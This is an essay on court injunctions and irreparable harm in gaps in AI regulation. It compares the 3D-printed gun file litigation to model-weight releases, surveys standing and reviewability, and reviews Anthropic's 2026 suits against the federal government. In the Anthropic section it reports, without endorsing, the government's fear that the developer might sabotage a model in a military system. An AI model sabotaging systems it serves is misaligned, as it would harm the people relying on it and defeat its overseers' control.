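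In October 2025, banks won an injunction from a federal court in Kentucky that blocked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from enforcing its open banking rule. The rule would have required banks to share customers' financial data with other companies for free when customers asked, with a first deadline of June 30, 2026. According to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025), the judge found that the banks would suffer irreparable injury because they could not recover their compliance costs, and that the injunction would not substantially harm others.

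However, the banks faced unusually little opposition from the bureau, which had changed its position after the 2024 election and had already asked the court to annul the rule. The injunction lasts until the bureau finishes writing a new rule, so the gap's length depends on an agency that no longer wanted the original rule.

Compliance costs do not always count as irreparable harm. In the AFL-CIO ruling of July 2026, Judge Boasberg agreed that the union could not recover its costs from the government, but held that irreparable harm must also be great, because otherwise an unrecoverable loss of $1 would be enough. The union had not estimated what it would cost to correct its records. It had also challenged only the rule's start date, so the judge ignored the cost of new software and training, which the union would have had to pay whenever the rule began. A company that challenged a whole AI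 rule and submitted a detailed budget could probably avoid both mistakes.

In October 2025, the Labor Department changed how it calculates minimum pay for foreign farmworkers on temporary visas and the Americans who work alongside them. The change lowered the minimum, and a farmworkers' union sued. On May 14, 2026, a judge refused to block the new method because the workers had not shown that irreparable harm was likely.

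No worker in the case had both shown a pay cut and described hardship to the court. Jose Cruz, a tractor driver in Washington state, said that a pay cut would force him to halve his family's grocery budget. The minimum for his work had fallen from $19.82 an hour to $16.53, but he had last earned $20.93, more than the old minimum, so the judge would not assume that his employer would now pay him less. Isabel Panfilo, a strawberry picker in California, had earned up to $19.35 an hour and now earned $16.90, but her statement did not mention trouble paying bills.

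The workers also had no old rule to return to, because a court in Louisiana had annulled the previous one in August 2025 and the method before that relied on a survey the Agriculture Department had just discontinued. The workers therefore asked the judge to make the Labor Department write a new method. The judge treated this as a mandatory injunction, an order to take action, for which the Ninth Circuit requires stronger proof and does not use its sliding scale. The same problem could arise with AI rules. If a government repealed a testing rule and then disbanded the team that ran the tests, a judge could not close the gap just by suspending the repeal.

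These four rulings, including the one against the Sierra Club, do not prove a pattern. None of them is about AI, and a business won only one of them. The legal reasoning is better evidence than the tally of outcomes. Boasberg, while ruling against a regulated organization, wrote that financial losses from a federal agency's rule usually qualify as unrecoverable, and people who want a rule kept have no comparable principle to rely on.

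The asymmetry probably makes it easier for courts to open a gap in AI oversight than to close one, but it is not necessarily unfair. A rule forces particular companies to spend money, whereas the harm from a repeal depends on what other people choose to do, and some will behave no worse than before. Plaintiffs who want to keep a restriction can also win if they show a specific release and a specific danger, as several states did when the federal government tried to allow the publication of files for 3D-printed guns.

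Courts also move more slowly than developers. The farmworkers asked for interim relief on December 22, 2025, and waited almost five months for an answer. Judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but plaintiffs still have to show irreparable harm and have even less time to gather the evidence.

### How British and European courts differ

In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon*, a 1975 patent case about surgical stitches, Britain's highest court required a claimant to show only a serious question to be tried, rather than the likely win that *Winter* requires. The judge then considers whether money could compensate the claimant later. If not, the judge considers whether the claimant could compensate the defendant for an injunction that turns out to be wrong, and then weighs the remaining hardships. If those hardships are about equal, the judge will usually preserve the status quo.

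According to *Interlocutory Injunctions Since Cyanamid* (2009), critics of the change regretted losing a quick and fairly cheap way of settling disputes, since judges would no longer give an early view on who was right. A British campaign group that wanted to stop an AI release would find it easier to get past the first step than an American group would. But claimants normally have to promise to cover the defendant's losses if they lose at trial, and few campaign groups could afford to cover a large AI developer's losses from postponing a product.

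The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about logging in Białowieża, one of Europe's last primeval forests. In 2016 Poland approved a large increase in logging there, saying it had to stop an outbreak of bark beetles. The European Commission sued under EU conservation law and asked the court to halt the logging until judgment. The court ordered a temporary halt in July 2017 and confirmed it in November, with an exception for public safety. It threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day for any violation.

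Like American courts, the Court of Justice requires a credible legal case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, and it balances the interests on both sides. But it handled uncertainty differently, applying the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is settled. The court found urgency because no scientific evidence ruled out, beyond reasonable doubt, that the logging would do irreversible damage. Under *Wisconsin Gas*, the same uncertainty would have counted against the Commission. Poland argued that the beetles would also do irreversible damage, but it did not persuade the court that pausing the logging for a few months would cause serious harm. In April 2018 the court ruled that the logging had broken EU law.

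A similar approach to AI would help the plaintiff in the last row of the table, who faces a small chance of an enormous loss, but it is unclear whether the court would take it. The precautionary principle comes from the environmental part of the EU treaties, and although judges have extended it to public health, software is far removed from both fields. The court was also applying a conservation law that was still in force. It could not use the principle alone to bring back the AI Act's original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, which EU legislators had postponed.

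## The 3D-printed gun cases: stopping a release of files during a rule change

On July 27, 2018, the US State Department gave a Texas company permission to publish files for making guns on a 3D printer. A federal judge suspended the permission four days later. The states that sued kept winning until 2021, when an appeals court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the decision. The case is the closest American precedent for model weights published during a gap in oversight, because anyone can copy the files, nobody can recall them, and the company could publish only after the government changed a rule.

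### Why the government treated gun files as exports

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in Austin in 2012 to give people access to guns outside the usual system of licenses and serial numbers. In May 2013 he fired the Liberator, a 3D-printed, single-shot plastic pistol, and published the design the next day. About 100,000 people downloaded it in the first two days, according to the Victoria and Albert Museum's *The Liberator*.

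On May 8, the State Department asked the company to take its files down. Exporting a weapon on the US Munitions List, or technical data about one, requires a license. The department argued that posting a file online was an export because foreigners could download it. The company complied, but copies stayed on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The department wanted the data removed from public access, which Wilson said "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*.

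The company asked for a formal ruling on its files, waited almost two years and sued in Texas in 2015. It argued that the government could not require permission before people published information, and it asked for a preliminary injunction so it could post files during the case. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused the injunction by two votes to one.

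The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would restrict the company's speech for a while, whereas wrongly granting it would let the company post files while the case continued that "would remain online essentially forever". The dissenting judge objected that even a short loss of free speech is irreparable, and that many of the files were already online. The majority replied that the company also planned to publish many new ones.

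Companies can often prove irreparable harm more easily than people who want to keep a rule. In this case the court assumed the company had proved it, but the company still lost because the harm on the other side would have been permanent. A developer that asked a judge to suspend a rule against publishing weights could lose for the same reason.

### Four days in July 2018

The State Department had won in both lower courts, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The department then settled, agreeing to propose a rule taking the files off the Munitions List and to let the company publish at once through a "temporary modification" of the list and a letter of approval. The department did not explain in the settlement why it no longer believed its warnings about the files.

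The public had little chance to object. The proposed rule did not mention 3D-printed guns, and the government released the settlement on July 10, the day after the comment period closed. The department had received about 3,000 comments by then, few of them about gun files. More than 106,000 emails followed once people learned of the settlement, according to the dissenting judge in a later appeal.

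The modification and the letter came out on Friday, July 27. Defense Distributed had said it would publish on August 1, but it posted files immediately. Fleishman (2018), in *3D-Printed Gun Downloads Halted by U.S. District Judge*, reported that downloads resumed over the weekend. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on Monday, and on Tuesday Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, issued a temporary restraining order.

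Nobody has published an exact count of downloads for those days. A radio reporter quoted by WBGO estimated thousands in four days and noted that people were already sharing the plans on other sites. Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose state joined the lawsuit, estimated that more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for AR-15 rifles, according to All3DP's *Federal Judge Blocks Release of 3D Gun Models*. Both figures are far below the 100,000 downloads of 2013, probably because many people already had the Liberator. They are weak evidence of how far the new files spread, since anyone with one copy can make more.

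Lasnik's order bound only federal officials, who had to act as if they had never issued the modification or the letter. This put the company back under export law, which carried prison terms of up to 20 years for deliberate violations, so Lasnik did not have to order a publisher to stay silent. New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened to sue the company if it did not stop publishing by August 1.

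### How the states proved irreparable harm

On August 27, Lasnik replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018). He applied the usual four-part test and found that the states would probably win because the department had not notified Congress 30 days before removing items from the Munitions List, as the law required.

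For evidence of harm, the states relied heavily on what the department had told the Texas court in 2015. One of its senior officials had concluded that publishing the files would lead to working plastic guns that ordinary security equipment could hardly detect, and that terrorists and other criminals might use them. Lasnik reasoned that the states faced the same danger because they use metal detectors in courthouses and jails and rely on serial numbers to trace guns.

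The judge found it enough that undetectable guns would "likely increase the threat of gun violence", and did not require proof of a particular future crime. He listed assassinations, school shootings and hijackings in the states that sued, but did not connect any of them to a printed gun. This test is much more lenient than the *Wisconsin Gas* standard, and a judge in Washington, D.C., might have refused the injunction on the same evidence.

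Lasnik also had an easier question than a judge in an AI case would have, because the defendants did not dispute that the injuries were irreparable. The government argued instead that it had not caused them, since the Munitions List controls exports and the states feared domestic crimes. Lasnik answered that "there is no 'domestic' internet". Keeping the files off the web had also made them harder for Americans to find.

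The government promised to enforce a 1988 law against undetectable guns, but Lasnik found little comfort in a prosecution that would begin after somebody had died. AI developers sometimes argue that existing laws against hacking and fraud are enough. Lasnik's objection would apply to that argument too if the harm is grave and the offender is hard to find.

### Which status quo the judge preserved

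By the time Lasnik first ruled, the files were online with the government's written approval, so freezing the situation as it stood on July 31 would have left them there. Lasnik defined the status quo as the last uncontested state of affairs before the dispute, and placed it before July 27, when the files were still on the Munitions List. On that view, the states were asking for an order that barred the government from acting, which is easier to win than one that requires it to act.

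The states were challenging the change of July 2018, so it makes sense to place the last uncontested moment just before it. One could argue for a date before the department's letter of May 2013, since Defense Distributed had been contesting the controls for years. In any gap in oversight, if a judge treats the repeal itself as the start of the dispute, a developer cannot turn its own release into the new status quo by publishing quickly.

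### Harm when copies already circulate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had supported the company in the Texas case, objected that posting the files again could not cause irreparable harm because they had been easy to find online for years. The company made a similar argument in court about nine of its files.

Lasnik gave several answers:

- It was unclear how easily people could find the nine files. A skilled user might locate a copy in a remote corner of the internet, but that did not make it harmless to post them on the company's own site.
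- Nobody had shown when the files first went online, or whether the government had approved.
- The company had not yet released many other files, and it planned to develop more.
- The company's long fight to publish, and the alarm that this caused, suggested that publication would make a difference.

The third answer is the strongest, because an injunction can still protect a file that nobody has seen. The last is weak, since a company might fight for years over a principle. The first depends on how many people would use an official site but not search for a pirated copy, which nobody measured. For the Liberator, Cato was probably right that anyone determined to have it could get it. The Fifth Circuit found in 2016 that the files from 2013 were still on The Pirate Bay.

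With model weights, this dispute would be about marginal risk. A judge could do little about an open model that people have downloaded millions of times, but could still stop the release of a more capable one. The developer would have to show that its new model adds nothing important, which would conflict with advertising it as an improvement.

### The speech objection

Cato also objected that a gun design is only information. It argued that patent offices publish detailed descriptions of weapons, and that the crime is building an illegal gun, not explaining how to build one. The company argued that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

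Lasnik did not decide whether computer code is speech. He assumed that the company had a right to publish and weighed it against the harm to the states. The company could still email or mail the files within the United States, so the right was "currently abridged" but still existed. This burden was "dwarfed" by the harm the states faced. Avoiding the constitutional question made sense in an urgent case, but it makes the injunction weak authority for anyone who has to answer that question.

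Other courts have tried to decide how far the First Amendment protects computer code, and they disagree. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld limits on a program for unlocking DVDs because the limits applied to what the code did, not what it expressed.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it is expressive. The case concerned a November 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed lost because it had declined the trial judge's invitation to explain what its files expressed.

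In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition asking the Supreme Court to take the case, Defense Distributed (2026) stresses the disagreement between the appeals courts.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling could also improve technology companies' chances of speech protection if judges find their code expressive enough. Model weights are hard to classify because they are billions of numbers that no person can read, which makes them look like purely functional code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer could present that as the expressive use the Third Circuit requires.

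### From the 2019 judgment to the Ninth Circuit

Lasnik's final judgment in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), issued on November 12, annulled the temporary modification and the letter. He found that the department had failed to notify Congress and had considered only whether small guns gave the United States a military advantage, although Congress had told it to consider world peace and national security too. The department had also dropped its earlier findings without explanation. Lasnik would not consider the company's argument that the government had changed the list to avoid violating the First Amendment, because the department had never given that reason. An agency that openly cited free speech when withdrawing a rule on AI models would be harder to challenge.

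The judge refused a permanent injunction because the State Department did not seem about to do the same thing again. Ten weeks later, on January 23, 2020, the department reached much the same result through the normal procedure, publishing a final rule that moved most small firearms and their technical data from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's oversight. Commerce restricted gun files, but only those posted online and ready to load into a 3D printer. A publisher might therefore avoid the restriction by posting a file in another format, and the states had evidence that converting such a file takes almost no expertise.

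This time the states sued on the day the rules came out, more than six weeks before they took effect. Judge Richard Jones ruled on March 6, three days before the effective date, in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). He relied on the findings of harm from the first case and kept the gun files on the Munitions List. The government's advance notice gave the states time to get this ruling before a gap opened.

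Jones's order was also much narrower than the states had first requested. The rules covered products under an estimated 10,000 export licenses, nearly all unrelated to 3D printing. After the hearing, the states asked him to block the change only for gun files, and the government conceded that this was workable. The rest took effect on March 9 (Halliday and Hanna, 2020, *Judge Enjoins Trump Administration's Easing of Restrictions on 3-D Gun Blueprints*). A judge could similarly suspend the repeal of a broad AI rule only for the few models that pose a serious danger.

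The Ninth Circuit reversed Jones by two votes to one on April 27, 2021, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). A 1989 statute bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items for the Munitions List. Lasnik had read "designation" to cover only additions to the list, but the majority held that the word also covers removals. The majority also found Commerce's rule unreviewable, because Congress had exempted that department's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act.

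The dissenting judge, Robert Whaley, thought Congress had meant to make it easy to add weapons to the list and harder to remove them. He also doubted the department's candor about the settlement. But he agreed that courts could not review the Commerce rule.

The Ninth Circuit decided that courts had no power to review the rules, so it did not discuss irreparable harm. It neither approved nor rejected what Lasnik and Jones had said about copies, speech or the status quo. Their reasoning may still persuade other judges, but it is not binding precedent because they were trial judges. The Ninth Circuit had already dismissed a separate appeal against Lasnik's own judgment as moot in 2020.

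Jones's injunction stayed in force until May 26, 2021, when the ruling formally took effect, according to the Federal Register. Commerce then took over the files. The legal position changed three times in eight years:

| Period | Rule on posting the files online |
|---|---|
| May 2013 to July 27, 2018 | The State Department required a license |
| July 27 to July 31, 2018 | Publication allowed |
| July 31, 2018, to May 26, 2021 | The State Department required a license again, because of court orders |
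| Since May 26, 2021 | Commerce controls files that are ready for a 3D printer |

The gap in oversight therefore lasted four days, and the lawsuits kept the old rule in force for almost three more years.

### What became of the files

Defense Distributed had taken the files off its website by July 31, 2018. From August to November it sold them by mail on USB drives and memory cards, which the injunction allowed within the United States. It put them back on its website in 2020, with encrypted transfers and screening that turns away people outside the country and unlicensed people in New Jersey. Taking the files down did not remove the copies people had made in 2013 and July 2018.

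The injunctions therefore kept the company from offering the files to the whole world, but did not recall any copies already released. They probably helped most with files the company had not yet published, though nobody has measured how many people they kept from getting a gun file.

### What carries over to model weights

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning applies best to AI. Model weights that a developer publishes under a temporary order stay public even if the order turns out to be a mistake, just as gun files do. A judge can recognize this without understanding much about AI.

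The timing problem also applies to model weights, and is worse for them. Lasnik ruled one day after the states sued, about as fast as a court can act, but the files had already been online for four days. People needed only a few hours to download Kimi K3. The states could have sued soon after July 10, when the settlement became public. A group worried about a model release would likewise need to go to court before the release date.

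The states' best evidence was the government's own earlier findings, and opponents of an AI release may have nothing similar. The State Department had examined particular files, ruled that they needed a license and described the danger under oath. The US government tests AI models in its voluntary review, but the tests are classified and the review leaves out open-weight models. An agency that wants its rule to survive a change of administration should probably publish what it expects to happen without the rule.

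The biggest difference from AI is that Lasnik could restore an existing control. The United States has no equivalent of the Munitions List for most model weights, and even the AI Diffusion framework exempted published weights. If a developer planned to publish a dangerous open model, a judge could not stop the release by undoing a repeal, because no earlier rule covered such releases.

Even where a control existed, the Ninth Circuit's decision could block a lawsuit. If a state had sued in 2025 to save the Diffusion framework, a Commerce Department export rule, the government could have argued that Commerce's export decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the section that lets courts suspend an agency's action. The state would probably have lost before the court considered harm. A testing rule under a different statute would not have this problem.

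The balance of hardships would also be different for an open model. In 2018 the government named no hardship of its own, and the company could point only to its speech rights. An open model, unlike a gun file, is useful to hospitals, software companies, researchers and many others, and some of them would tell the judge what they stood to lose. The 25 companies that signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open models would be obvious witnesses. Their losses would weigh heavily against a speculative danger, but less heavily if the developer could offer a hosted version of the model during the case.

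## Who can go to court over a gap in AI oversight

The states that challenged the release of gun files had been winning for almost three years when the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review the government's decision. Many lawsuits over the repeal of an AI rule would fail much sooner. Before a judge considers irreparable harm, the plaintiff has to show that they are entitled to sue, that the law lets courts review the decision, and that an order against the government would change what a developer does.

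### Who has a stake in a repealed rule

Federal courts require plaintiffs to have standing, which means they face a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. A developer that has to pay for safety tests easily meets this requirement. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that standing is substantially harder to prove for people the government is not regulating. Someone who wants a testing rule restored has to show that its repeal will lead a developer to release something it would otherwise hold back, and that the release will hurt them in particular.

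A 2024 Supreme Court case shows how hard it is to sue over loosened regulation. Doctors who opposed abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe the drug, and the justices unanimously found their predicted injuries too speculative to let them sue. The Court added that even if nobody else could sue, that would not be a reason to let these doctors do so. An AI safety group would be in much the same position, since it usually doesn't build the model or expect to be the first one harmed.

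States have a better chance of being allowed to sue. In the gun case, they could point to courthouses and jails that they had to protect. A state that runs hospitals and water systems could make a similar argument about a model that helps people attack computers, especially if criminals had already attacked those systems.

People can also sue over the loss of information that a statute entitles them to see. This would help a group challenging the repeal of a rule that made developers publish their safety tests. It would not have helped anyone challenge the repeal of Executive Order 14110, under which developers reported to the government rather than the public.

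### Decisions that courts rarely review

Even a state with clear standing could not realistically have stopped the revocation of Executive Order 14110 in court, because *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) held that the president's actions cannot be reviewed under the Administrative Procedure Act. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) also ruled out most constitutional claims based on a president exceeding a statute, holding that doing so does not automatically violate the Constitution.

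In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin relied on *Dalton* in ruling on Anthropic's challenge to President Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using the company's products. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers, the only one of Anthropic's five claims that failed against every defendant. She could still stop agencies from carrying out the instruction because they were parties to the case and the president was not.

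Suing the agencies works when a president tells them to do something unlawful. It would not have worked against the revocation of Order 14110, because the Defense Production Act allowed the president to demand reports from developers but did not require him to. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but had not finalized it when Trump took office. If it had, someone could at least have challenged a decision to withdraw the regulation.

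Export controls are even harder to defend in court because the Commerce Department's export work is exempt from that act, as the states learned in the gun case. The exemption doesn't bar constitutional claims, but those mostly help people whom the government restricts, since nobody has a constitutional right to make the government control someone else's exports. For example, a developer that could not send its weights abroad might argue that the control violated its freedom of speech, as Defense Distributed did.

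An agency can also leave a rule in place but stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs states used for lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, because an agency has to choose how to spend limited money and staff. The Court left open whether judges could step in when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties.

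The Commerce Department's May 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a general policy, so a challenger would have had a better argument than the prisoners did. The export exemption would probably still have defeated the lawsuit. Courts were therefore unlikely to close either of the two main federal gaps that opened in 2025, however strong the evidence of harm.

### Why the developer is usually missing from the case

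A lawsuit over a repeal is filed against the agency that repealed the rule. Any resulting order binds that agency, its staff and anyone who actively works with them to get around it. It does not bind a developer that publishes its own model for its own reasons.

In the gun case, the states also named Defense Distributed as a defendant, but restoring the old control was enough to stop it. Restoring a testing rule could also stop a developer that has not yet published its model's weights. If the weights are already public, the agency would regain power only over future releases.

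A plaintiff could sue the developer directly, but would need to show that it did something unlawful. This is difficult during a gap in oversight because the most relevant rule is not in force, so the plaintiff has to rely on older law, such as negligence or copyright. The court would also need authority over the developer, and an American judge has little practical power over a company in Beijing that publishes its weights from there.

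Restoring the rule may not help private plaintiffs either. For example, only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's rewritten AI law, so a rejected job applicant could not sue an employer for violating it.

### When a repeal is open to challenge

An ordinary agency rule is much easier to defend. When the US government withdrew a requirement in 1981 that car makers install airbags or automatic seat belts, the car insurer State Farm sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a rule, just as it must for issuing one. The agency had failed to do so, partly because it never considered simply requiring airbags.

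Insurers may be better plaintiffs than campaign groups because they can point to payouts they expect to make. State Farm expected to pay for injuries that airbags would have prevented. A company that insures hospitals against cyberattacks could make a similar argument about the repeal of an AI testing rule, using its own claims records as evidence. It would still have to connect the expected attacks to models that the rule would have caught.

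*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) limits this duty to explain. In that case, about a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

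Suppose an agency requires testing because it has found that some models could help people make biological weapons. A new administration could repeal the rule by saying that it agrees the danger exists but gives more weight to innovation, and a court would probably defer to it. If the administration said instead that the danger did not exist, it would have to explain what had changed since the earlier finding.

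*Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017) is more useful against a sudden suspension. The Environmental Protection Agency had suspended parts of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas wells for 90 days while it reconsidered them. Environmental groups challenged the suspension in the D.C. Circuit, which annulled it on July 3, about a month after it began. The court held that an agency must follow its own final rule until it properly changes it, and that the statute the EPA cited gave it no power to suspend this one. Because the court decided that the suspension was unlawful, the groups did not have to prove irreparable harm.

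A month is fast for a court, but a developer could easily publish a model in that time. The ruling helps only when a final rule exists and the Administrative Procedure Act covers it. Even then, the agency can usually repeal the rule through the proper procedure, so the plaintiff may gain only a delay of about a year.

The table applies these obstacles to the gaps that opened in 2025 and 2026.

| Gap | Who might have sued | Main obstacle |
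|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Order 14110 | A state | The president is not an agency, and no statute required the reports |
| Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | A state | Congress exempted the department's export work from the Administrative Procedure Act |
| Pause of Colorado's AI Act | Residents whom the act would have protected | Both sides in the case had agreed to the pause, so residents would have had to ask to join |
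| Postponement of the EU's high-risk duties | An EU government | It would have had to show that the legislators broke a higher rule of EU law |
| Exclusion of open models from the US review | Nobody obvious | The review is voluntary, and its framework is secret |

### Anthropic's two cases

The most detailed rulings on irreparable harm in an AI dispute come from a developer's case against the government, so standing was not a serious obstacle. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. On February 27, 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally labeled the company a "supply chain risk" on March 3.

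Hegseth labeled Anthropic under two statutes, and a challenge under one of them can go only to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. The one in the D.C. Circuit concerned only the label under that statute, and the one before Judge Lin in San Francisco covered the other label and the wider bans.

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bases the decision on three kinds of harm, the first of which is constitutional. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and Ninth Circuit precedent treats the loss of constitutional rights as irreparable harm. Anthropic did not have to show that it had stopped speaking.

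The second was damage to its reputation and customer relationships. Three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed close to signing, and some customers had switched to other companies' models. The third was lost revenue, which Anthropic's finance chief estimated at hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in 2026. Lost revenue is usually reparable, but the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not recover the money from it.

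Lin also limited the burden of her order on the government. The government's main fear was that Anthropic might sabotage a model in a military system, and she answered that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She set Anthropic's bond at only $100 because the government had not shown that the order would cost it anything.

Thirteen days later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other label. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses, but called its interests "primarily financial". Unlike Lin, they wanted evidence that the company's speech had actually suffered.

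They also cited Anthropic's own statements against it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly reassured customers that the label would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and had told staff that the public saw the company as heroes. Reassuring customers in this way makes it harder for a company to prove its injury.

The judges weighed this harm, which they saw as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the military's interests during a war. They thought a stay would make the Pentagon keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted. They did not consider who was likely to win, but they sped up the case because Anthropic had raised substantial questions.

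### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin was considering bans that applied to every federal agency and, as written, to any business between Anthropic and a military contractor, while the D.C. Circuit was considering a label that covered only work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction had also taken effect by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, which probably made the remaining harm look smaller.

Lin had already found that the government had probably broken the law, and under Ninth Circuit precedent such a finding weighs heavily in favor of an injunction when the violation is constitutional. The D.C. Circuit left the question of whether the government had probably broken the law for later, so it compared only the harms to each side.

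The courts disagreed most sharply over the burden that relief would place on the government. Lin showed that a judge could block a label and still leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit could perhaps have done something similar, and its claim that a stay would force the military to keep Claude is questionable. But a stay might have let contractors keep using Claude in military work from which the Pentagon had decided to remove it, at least until the department ended that use another way.

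The refusal had lasting effects because the D.C. Circuit did not decide the case until September 25, and by then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to competitors' models. A win that day would have come too late to save most of Anthropic's role in that work.

### The later rulings

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made her decision final on August 27. The government argued that Anthropic had not been badly hurt, since it still spoke freely and its valuation had risen. Lin answered that this showed the injunction was working. She also refused to delay her order by a week, because the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. The same reasoning could help a plaintiff who persuades a judge to keep an AI rule in force during a lawsuit, because developers who comply for months without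 much trouble will find it harder to argue that the rule is ruinous.

Anthropic won its constitutional claims against every agency that had acted on Trump's instruction. It also claimed that the agencies had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by cutting it off without legal authority. That claim succeeded against the Pentagon and eight other agencies. It failed against five more, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the Act generally covers only final decisions and the evidence did not show that those five had made one. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access to Claude until it received further guidance. An agency could stop applying an AI rule indefinitely in the same way, then argue that it had not yet made a decision that anyone could challenge.

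The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority concluded that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a company openly insisting on the terms of its contract.

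The D.C. ruling differs from Lin's partly because the statutes differ. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the D.C. case refers to "any person". Lin also looked closely at the government's motives and found that it had acted to punish criticism, whereas the D.C. majority deferred more to the government's judgment on national security.

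Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November 20. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

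### People harmed by AI systems

Copyright owners have struggled to get early relief because courts can usually put a price on a license. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal judge in California to stop Anthropic from training new models on their song lyrics, and Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. The publishers said they were losing control over their works and losing bargaining power in a new market for AI licenses. Lee found no adequate proof that training had damaged their reputation or the value of their songs, and damages could repay lost license fees.

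Anthropic had already agreed to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics, which gave the publishers part of what they wanted. A hosted model makes this kind of compromise possible, because the developer can maintain a filter while the case continues. The developer of an open-weight model could not make the same promise about copies on other people's computers.

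Targets of sexual deepfakes should find irreparable harm easier to prove, because money cannot make people forget an image. In January 2026, the commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her that people had made with its Grok chatbot, and asked for an immediate order to prevent more. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Disputes over where a case should be heard can take up the time when an interim order would be most useful.

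Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works against online sexual abuse, had more success. In March 2026 it won an Amsterdam court order requiring xAI to stop Grok from generating nude images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of violation. Plaintiffs in Dutch interim proceedings must show an urgent interest, which is easier than showing irreparable harm under *Winter*. The court could order changes to Grok because xAI runs it on its own servers.

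In the United States, some victims can get a remedy without going to court. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and victims do not have to prove irreparable harm. But the act deals with images on platforms, so it cannot stop someone from making more with a model on their own computer.

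### Who obtains interim relief

The clearest winners in the American cases were challenging something the government had done to them. They include Anthropic in California and Christopher Kohls, a maker of parody videos, who persuaded a federal judge in October 2024 to block most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls did not need to show lost income because courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm. xAI also got its pause in Colorado, but only because the state agreed to it.

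These cases are too few to establish a firm pattern, and Anthropic's defeat in Washington is an obvious exception. Anthropic had documented losses that it could never recover, but the court gave more weight to the government's wartime needs. The burden an order would place on the other side seems to matter at least as much as who is asking for it.

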